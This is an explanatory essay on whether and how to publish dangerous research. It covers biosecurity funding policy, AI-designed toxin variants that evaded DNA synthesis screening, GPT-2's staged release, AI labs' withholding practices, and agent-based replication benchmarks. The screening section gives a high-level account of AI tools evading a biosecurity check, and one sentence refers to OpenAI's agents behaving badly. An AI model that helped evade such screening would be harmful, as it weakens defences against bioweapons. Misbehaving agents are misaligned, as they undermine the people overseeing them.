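After the dispute, the US government focused on which experiments to fund. It issued policies on risky biology in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and a combined policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House issued Executive Order 14292 on 5 May. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research (roughly, experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous).

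The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives its release date as 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects. Fouchier's experiment would very probably fall under the ban.

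If a project only might lead to such an outcome, a single independent body reviews it before an agency can fund it. The policy also bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern". Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one looks at the possible consequences of the research. The new rule therefore covers organisms nobody thought to list, but it is less predictable because scientists have to judge what experts in their field would expect an experiment to produce.

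The policy contains little about papers. If a journal asks authors to identify such research, they must describe their precautions, and journals "should consider" setting up special review procedures. A research institution must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy gives no guidance on how to recognise it. If an experiment never takes place, nobody has to decide how much of its method to print, but the world also loses any benefit from it. The ban covers only federally funded research, and institutions that take no federal money are merely "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. A funding ban on AI capability research would have even less effect, because companies pay for most of the expensive work themselves.

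The policy does not prohibit work done purely on computers, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make what the software has designed. An interagency group is to follow developments where biology and AI meet (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

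The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### Toxins that the screening software missed

Some companies make DNA to order and use software to check whether a customer's sequence resembles the gene for a known toxin or part of a dangerous virus. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. AI tools for protein design threaten this check because they can propose a protein with a similar shape to a known toxin, and possibly a similar effect, but a noticeably different sequence.

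The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that in 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with the protein designer David Baker on AI-generated alternatives to one well-known toxin. Virtually all of these passed the screening at four DNA companies. When Horvitz and Wittmann brought a paper on the work to a workshop that October, a White House biosecurity official told them that they probably didn't want to distribute it. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates their technical report to 27 October 2023.

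The larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, nearly two years later. Wittmann, Horvitz and ten co-authors, several of them from companies that make or use screening software, tested four screening systems. According to heise online's *Study*, they used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, and thousands got through the screening.

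The developers then updated their software, and the new versions caught on average about 97% of the variants that the team considered most likely to be harmful. The team made none of the proteins and used computer predictions to estimate which variants would still work, so the share of working toxins that the software missed, before or after the update, is uncertain.

The researchers kept the flaw in the screening software confidential while they built and distributed a fix, as computer-security researchers do with flaws in other programs. This approach was suitable because only a few developers made screening software and each could fix its own product. Flu researchers in 2012 had no comparable way to make people immune to a new virus.

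The repair also covers only part of the problem. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that screening software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins that don't exist yet will be a significant challenge.

### Who can see the withheld data

The published paper explains the problem and reports the results, but readers must apply for some of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive material. Microsoft described several tiers when it announced the paper, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant project.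 Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

The restrictions have no fixed end date. IBBIS can declassify material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running. *Science* accepted the arrangement, although journals normally expect authors to make their data available.

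Enemark had proposed something similar for cases like Fouchier's. Under his "permit for targeted export", an author would give the government a list of recipients, and the government would license the transfer to them. The government would then send the findings and the list to all members of the Biological Weapons Convention. This was meant to prevent suspicion of a secret weapons programme, but it would also have given the methods to more than 150 governments.

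The 2025 team had several advantages over the flu researchers. It decided on its own to withhold the material and arranged access before publication, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already submitted their papers when the board intervened. The main users of the 2025 data were a fairly small group of screening specialists, while any country with poultry potentially had an interest in the flu mutations. Readers could also understand the main finding without the sensitive files. The export problem was smaller too, although withheld files that counted as listed technology could still require a licence for some recipients.

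It is hard to say how much protection the arrangement gives. The design tool was open source, so a specialist could produce new variants without asking IBBIS. The withheld files would mainly have saved that person work. The strongest protection came from repairing the screening software before the paper appeared.

### Sorting biological data before training

Some scientists want to apply similar tiers to the data used to train biological AI models. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in *Science* a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most data would remain open. The stricter levels would apply to data from which a model could learn how a virus's genes affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Researchers would use the most sensitive data only inside secure computing systems.

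The makers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, had already excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. This makes the model less capable with such viruses, but someone who has the model's weights and the missing data can try to train the knowledge back in. Leaving data out of a model therefore protects more if the data are hard to get elsewhere. It is too late to restrict much of the older data. Fouchier's mutation data would be an obvious candidate for a strict level if he had produced them this year, but they have been public since 2012.

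### The cost in checking, and the problem of numbers

A scientist who doubts the 97% figure has to ask a committee for the withheld files she needs to test it. She may have to wait, and she must sign an agreement that could limit what she reveals when she explains an error. People without a university or company affiliation may find it harder to show that they are legitimate. The committee could reduce these problems by giving the full files to a few independent teams and asking them to publish whether the results are correct, but readers would then have to trust those teams.

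This would be a serious loss in AI research, where claims about training methods often fail when retested. If the inventors of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues retested had sent their formulas only to approved readers, the exaggerated speed-ups might have gone uncorrected for longer. A committee chosen by the inventors would also have felt some pressure to turn away their harshest critics.

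Tiered access also becomes less secure as more people use it. Suppose each approved reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the material in a given year. With 20 readers, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. With 5,000 readers, it is about 99%. The rate is invented, and careful monitoring could lower it. But thousands of engineers would want a method that halves the cost of training, so a committee would have to either refuse most of them or accept that the method would leak.

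Withheld material is also easier to protect when it is too long to memorise. A reader who wants to leak tens of thousands of protein sequences has to copy a file, which a secure computing system can block or record. The same precautions could work for a model's weights. They would not stop an approved reader from memorising the three-line core of the Muon optimiser and writing it down at her next job.

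## AI laboratories' own review before publication, from GPT-2 to 2026

An AI company's own staff usually decide whether to publish its discoveries. No government advisory board reviews the manuscript first, as one did with Fouchier's. The first such decision to cause a wide public argument concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), the company wrote that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, particularly the mass production of fake news, product reviews and comments. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI published a technical paper describing the model's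 design, how the team had chosen the training text, and how four versions of different sizes performed. It also released the weights of the smallest version, but withheld the three larger sets of weights, the training text and the training code.

OpenAI had thus applied a form test, publishing the idea and withholding the artefact. The idea wasn't much of a secret anyway, since GPT-2 was mostly a bigger version of its predecessor, trained on more and better-chosen text. Anyone who read the paper knew roughly how to reproduce the model, but still needed the text, the chips and some good engineers.

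### Nine months of staged release

The version OpenAI released in February was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. In May the company announced a "staged release", in which each version would be larger than the last, and published one about a quarter of full size. It released a half-size version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), explains that the gaps gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI.

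*How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises what OpenAI had learned after six months. OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, which were only the smaller ones. The first finding weakens the second, because OpenAI would probably miss much of any misuse if people can't recognise the model's text.

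By then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They put the computing cost at about $50,000. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, and that partial publication was therefore futile. Their replication showed this only for people with similar skills and computing resources, which ordinary spammers lack. But once the students posted their weights, spammers needed neither. A company that publishes its method but withholds its model therefore depends on everyone who can replicate the model to withhold it too.

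Critics mostly argued from computer security. Gokaslan pointed out that security researchers often withhold a software flaw for only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to them to build protections. A University of Washington team designed a model, Grover, to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team published the code, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later.

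OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to generate, and that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

### Who gains from a publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the arguments from computer security hold for AI. They set out a method for judging whether a publication will help attackers more than defenders. The method covers only deliberate misuse. It also leaves out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so its result is one of several considerations in deciding whether to publish.

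The method starts with what attackers would know without the publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery themselves or hear of it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude the argument, common among researchers, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. That is sensible if the field can agree on a rule, but a laboratory that withholds its work alone may lose the credit while the knowledge spreads anyway.

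The next question is whether attackers could absorb and apply the knowledge. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and they may need money, equipment and skills that a paper doesn't provide. Publication matters most for groups in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the result but not to discover it themselves.

Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a result. Ten could discover it unaided, and 60 couldn't use the paper if they had it, so publishing the paper helps the other 30. If working code would let 40 of the 60 use the result, publishing the code as well raises the number helped to 70. These invented figures show why it matters which parts the authors release. The insight most helps skilled groups that would narrowly have failed to discover it, the code most helps less skilled groups, and the weights most help people who can't afford the training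 run. OpenAI mainly hindered people who couldn't afford the training run when it held back GPT-2's weights.

The method applies the same questions to defenders, about what they already know and can use, and adds the question of whether they can fix the problem. That depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they have read the paper, whether an effective solution exists and, if so, how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

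The answers to these questions are favourable for software flaws, because a manufacturer can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. They are much less favourable for locks. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which each building would have had to do separately. There may be no useful remedy for nuclear weapons, since, as Shevlane and Dafoe remark, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

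They expected AI to resemble locks more than software, because AI can imitate people and exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful in daily life and can't be patched. Automatic detectors help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. Grover's developers found that once a detector had filtered the model's articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Detecting faked voices might also mean monitoring everyone's calls and wrongly flagging some.

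Defenders may also gain less from publication because they already know more. Facebook, which would have had to handle much of the machine-written text, employed many AI researchers who might have made the same discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

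Their approach is harder to apply to the training method that halves costs. The groups in the Goldilocks zone are easy to identify, since they are developers with plenty of chips but too few researchers to find the method on their own. But the method isn't an attack, so there is nothing specific to patch. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on who gains most from cheap AI in each of thousands of uses, which the inventors have no good way to determine. Faster chips would raise the same problem.

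### What the companies say they do

By 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was withholding ideas as well as finished models. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from current and former staff, that described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often also had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said he could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers". Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly all large language models use it, including OpenAI's GPT-2.

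Some of these decisions were plainly commercial. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. It is hard to think of a safety reason for that. Another withheld paper is harder to judge because it described security weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, staff worried that publication would look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that its responsible disclosure policy gives the affected company a chance to act first, and that it has published some security papers this way. Delaying such a paper is good practice, but it also avoids a quarrel with a competitor, and outsiders can't tell from the paper's absence which reason mattered.

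Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that commercial pressure prevents companies from sharing some research as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Asked about limits on the speed of AI progress, which also include shortages of memory chips, he said it "may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A company that withholds a method for profit can therefore also slow the spread of capabilities, although it doesn't slow its own work.

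The policy may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that an analysis by Zeki, which tracks AI researchers' careers, links departures to the tighter rules. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But Anthropic, the most popular destination, also has a restrictive policy, so freedom to publish can't be the main attraction for most of those who left.

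Anthropic described that policy in *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023. It generally doesn't publish capability research, which it defines to include work that makes language models more efficient, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. The halved-cost method would fall under this policy. Anthropic gives safety as its reason, but it also sells access to its models, and a company that cared only about profit would keep the same methods secret. Its motive would be easier to check if it withheld work with no commercial value or revealed commercially valuable work.

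In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published, but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" without specifying which reason applied to which detail.

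### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

More recently, OpenAI has published results from models that nobody outside the company can use. In July 2025 it posted an experimental model's solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that a researcher credited "new experimental general-purpose techniques" without explaining them, much as OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained its o1 model. In 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing unsolved problems.

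In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), the company says it heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumour and the new model's performance encouraged it to set the model to work on the open problems, and it had its proof four days later. It later learned that the rumour came from two mathematicians' work on a related problem. The rumour was an attention hazard even though it was partly wrong.

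OpenAI's post described in some detail how the company had organised the search. It gave groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. A competitor with a strong model could copy this arrangement. The post includes almost nothing about how OpenAI trained the model, which is probably what competitors most wanted to know.

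On 21 September the company reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, and that it was still working out how to make such mathematical abilities more widely available. It had asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, whose nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group can advise companies but has no power over their decisions.

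AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It asked companies that did so anyway to publish significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asked them to report how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

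OpenAI followed part of this advice. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts as 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release included many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, as well as ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the problems attempted. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful consumer service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name. OpenAI rejected the group's first request, arguing that it needs to keep testing internal models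 on mathematics and other sciences.

With GPT-2, OpenAI had published the method and withheld the larger models, but this time it withheld both the method and the model and published the model's output. Nobody can learn from a theorem how to train the system that proved it, so the release directly gave away little capability. Competitors did learn that such a model exists and roughly how much computing it uses per result.

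Mathematicians can check the published proofs without access to the model. Checking began at once, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Outsiders can't verify claims about the model itself this way, such as how much help people gave it or how often it fails on problems of similar difficulty.

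Many mathematicians disliked the release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a colleague of the writer found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

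OpenAI says it published to advance mathematics and is working to release the model responsibly. Information Age suggests a commercial motive as well, since evidence of a very capable model could help the company's planned stock market listing. Safety concerns could explain why the model remained private in October, given how badly OpenAI's agents had behaved that summer, but cost, unfinished training or a wish to keep competitors uncertain could also explain it. The company has published no test results or internal review that would let an outsider judge how much each of these mattered.

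### Safety research that makes models stronger

Companies tend to describe safety research as the part of their research they are happy to share. That works as long as a result makes models safer without also making them more capable. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is a well-known problem case because its results can do both.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If an article has already mentioned Howard Morland, they make "Morland" a likely guess after the next "Howard". The team wanted to understand models well enough to make them safe. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this ability while developing H3, an alternative to the transformer. Earlier alternatives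 had been poor at recalling words from further back in a text, and H3 was better at it. H3 didn't displace the transformer, so the effect on capabilities was modest, but safety research had clearly helped people design a new kind of model.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that such effects could grow. He supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep it private if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. Engineers still improve models largely by trial and error, and someone who understood why a model works could improve it deliberately.

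The usual arguments for publishing also apply to mechanistic interpretability, where outside checks matter more than usual because the field is young and its explanations are easy to get wrong. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought there was no general answer, and that researchers should weigh how much each finding helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. They would show the riskier findings to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

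Secrecy is a weaker safeguard here than Soares suggests, because the companies best able to turn such findings into stronger models often have their own interpretability teams. If Anthropic had kept induction heads secret, its engineers could still have used them, but university researchers could not have checked the work. Secrecy would mainly have kept the idea from competitors, as a purely commercial policy would. Secrecy is easier to justify when a finding is unusually powerful and few others are close to making it.

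A trusted circle also creates practical problems. Somebody has to choose its members, and under US rules a result becomes subject to the EAR once its owners decide to keep it restricted. A purpose test would not help much either. It would have allowed Olsson's paper to be published because her team was working on safety, and Fu and Dao could still have read it and designed H3.

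## How much a published idea gives away

A laboratory that reveals an idea but hides the method is betting that competitors can't easily work out the method themselves. OpenAI did this in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it. This was a messy natural experiment in how much a hint helps competitors, because DeepSeek had much more to work with than OpenAI's announcement. Researchers have since run more controlled tests, in which they give AI agents a paper with varying amounts of the code and measure how much of the result the agents can reproduce.

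### What OpenAI revealed about o1

A language model can often solve harder problems if it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to do this well by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1, with one attempt per problem, solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school pupils. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

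Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and how well. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each question. OpenAI also said that o1 had learned to notice its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. It printed several complete chains of thought, so readers could see how long they were and how often the model backtracked.

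OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems, how much computing it used or how it scored the model's attempts. ChatGPT users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. The company cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning, which would have been excellent training material for a rival.

The scoring was probably the most important omission. A developer can grade only the final answer or every step. OpenAI had published research in 2023 that favoured grading the steps, and many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on such grades, perhaps combined with a search through possible next steps, as in a chess program. DeepSeek tried both step grading and search, then gave them up. A competitor working from a hint can therefore lose time on a plausible wrong guess.

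### The recipe DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The paper first describes a simpler experiment, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave V3, a general model it had released the month before, questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for separating its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning.

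For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the training compares every answer with the group's average:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r(i) is the reward for answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A(i), the advantage, sets how strongly training makes answers like this one more or less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and each correct one earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, takes that estimate from the group, so it doesn't need the second model.

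During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to o1's. Its answers grew longer, although nobody had programmed it to think for longer. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

DeepSeek dealt with this in R1 by training in four stages. It first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next it had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and retrained V3 on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1.

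In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, for about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives V3's own training time as 2.788 million H800 hours, so turning it into R1 took only about 5% as much computing as training V3. The V3 figure is still low for its time, and some people doubt it. Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B.

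### Hint, coincidence or copying?

The timing suggests that the announcement helped. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and the Chinese company Alibaba released a reasoning model about a week later. If both companies had known nothing about o1, it would be odd for them to have produced reasoning models so soon after it and so close together.

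But they had earlier work to build on. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, described reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in November. Moonshot, the company that scaled up Muon, published a recipe similar to DeepSeek's on the same day as R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that month that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The field may have been close to the discovery anyway, or the o1 announcement may have given everyone the same hint at once. It is hard to tell which, because Moonshot's researchers had read the announcement too.

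A third explanation is copying. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When *Nature*'s reviewers asked about this, DeepSeek denied doing it deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may have improved V3, but they can't easily explain the reinforcement learning, since OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from its customers and other groups soon got the same recipe to work on a small scale.

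DeepSeek's existing skill and computing power mattered at least as much as any of this. It had a strong model, engineers who had already used GRPO, and 512 chips for the reinforcement learning alone. Hardly any university had all of these. One case isn't enough to show how much each cause contributed, but most plausibly DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement which of its own projects deserved more people and chips. This is the kind of attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, and it most helps groups that already have the skill and computing power to act on it.

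### After the recipe was public

The effect of R1's paper is easier to see, because much weaker groups could use it. Within days, students at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a number puzzle for less than $30. Their 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations and check them. A model with half a billion parameters didn't, which fits the view that the recipe draws out abilities a model already has. The students reproduced the training effect, but their puzzle-solving model couldn't replace R1.

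DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Applying the reinforcement learning to it directly brought it to 47.0% on the AIME problems. Training the same starting model to imitate 800,000 worked examples, most of them R1's own solutions, brought it to 72.6% and took less computing. For someone with a medium-sized model, R1's outputs were therefore considerably more useful than the knowledge of how to make R1.

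Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how few such examples a developer might need. They collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models, and trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them for 26 minutes using 16 H100 chips. They also lengthened the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early. The model solved 57% of the AIME problems, compared with 45% for the o1 preview OpenAI had released in September. This result depended on what Alibaba had spent on the starting model and Google on the one that wrote the examples, so it doesn't prove that reasoning models cost almost nothing to make, as is sometimes claimed.

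### Giving agents the paper with and without the code

Researchers can test how much a published idea gives away by varying what an AI agent receives and counting how often it reproduces the published result. They can't test OpenAI's 2024 announcement this directly, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Tests on agents also give some idea of how far agents have already weakened rules that control code but leave papers unrestricted.

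In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, set how close the agent had to come, and allowed up to 96 hours of computing on an H100 chip. A separate AI model checked the logs to confirm that each number came from an experiment the agent had run. For papers released with code, data and weights, the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 results (41%). Without weights, it had to train the model itself and reproduced 9 of 33 (27%). Without code, it reproduced 4 of 33 (12%). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best in that last group, with 15%.

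By these figures, the strongest agent seems to do about three times as well with everything as with the paper and public data alone. But the three groups contain different papers, and those released without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Where weights were released, the agent sometimes only had to run a finished model. Each agent tried each paper only once, and there were so few papers that the difference between 41% and 27% could easily be chance, though the one between 41% and 12% probably isn't. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 may do much better.

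Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their chip allowance, so a lack of chips was rarely the problem. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote out the method but never checked any part of it against numbers in the paper, a step an experienced engineer wouldn't normally skip. Agents failed most of the time even when they had everything they needed, so releasing code and weights doesn't guarantee that the recipient can repeat the result.

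A stricter working routine might prevent some of these failures. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, made agents keep a written list of the results they had to reproduce and didn't let them finish until every result had recorded evidence. In twelve runs on four papers, working without the original code, the agents matched all 158 results on their lists. That is far higher than 12%, but the agents wrote the lists themselves and decided how close a result had to be to count as a match. The papers describe methods published between 2016 and 2023. At least three of these methods are well known, and the models behind the agents had probably been trained on other people's code for them. The case studies do show that an agent can complete a replication if something outside the agent keeps checking its work.

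### Removing the code piece by piece

Researchers can avoid the problem of comparing different papers by using one set of papers and deleting parts of the code. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, did this with four papers in a test called AutoExperiment. They blanked out functions, self-contained blocks of a program that averaged 26 lines. The agent got the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. To pass, it had to get every affected result within 5% of the original.

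With one function missing, the best agent passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, the figure was 9.6%, and with five missing, most agents scored close to zero. Most of this fall comes from needing every gap filled correctly. If an agent fills each gap correctly 36.5% of the time, and the gaps are independent, it will fill two correctly about 13% of the time (0.365²) and five less than 1% of the time. An agent that filled each gap correctly 90% of the time would fill all five 59% of the time. Real gaps aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but a moderate improvement in skill could let an agent that almost always fails succeed often.

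Kim and colleagues also tested agents without the paper. With one function missing from the code, this made almost no difference. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 34.1% of the time without the paper and 35.3% with it. The agent could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed completely. A laboratory that publishes nearly all of its code but withholds one sensitive function therefore gives away more than it might think, even if it never describes that function in writing. The test used models that are now well over a year old, and it gave agents only 30 minutes and a dollar's worth of model use per task.

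### Prose, pseudocode and the training speedrun

Another test closely resembles the halved-cost method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Keller Jordan's Muon came out of this contest. Between June 2024 and May 2025, a series of records cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the program behind one record and asked them to reach the next. Some agents had no help, while others received pseudocode, a description in prose, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

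share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half.

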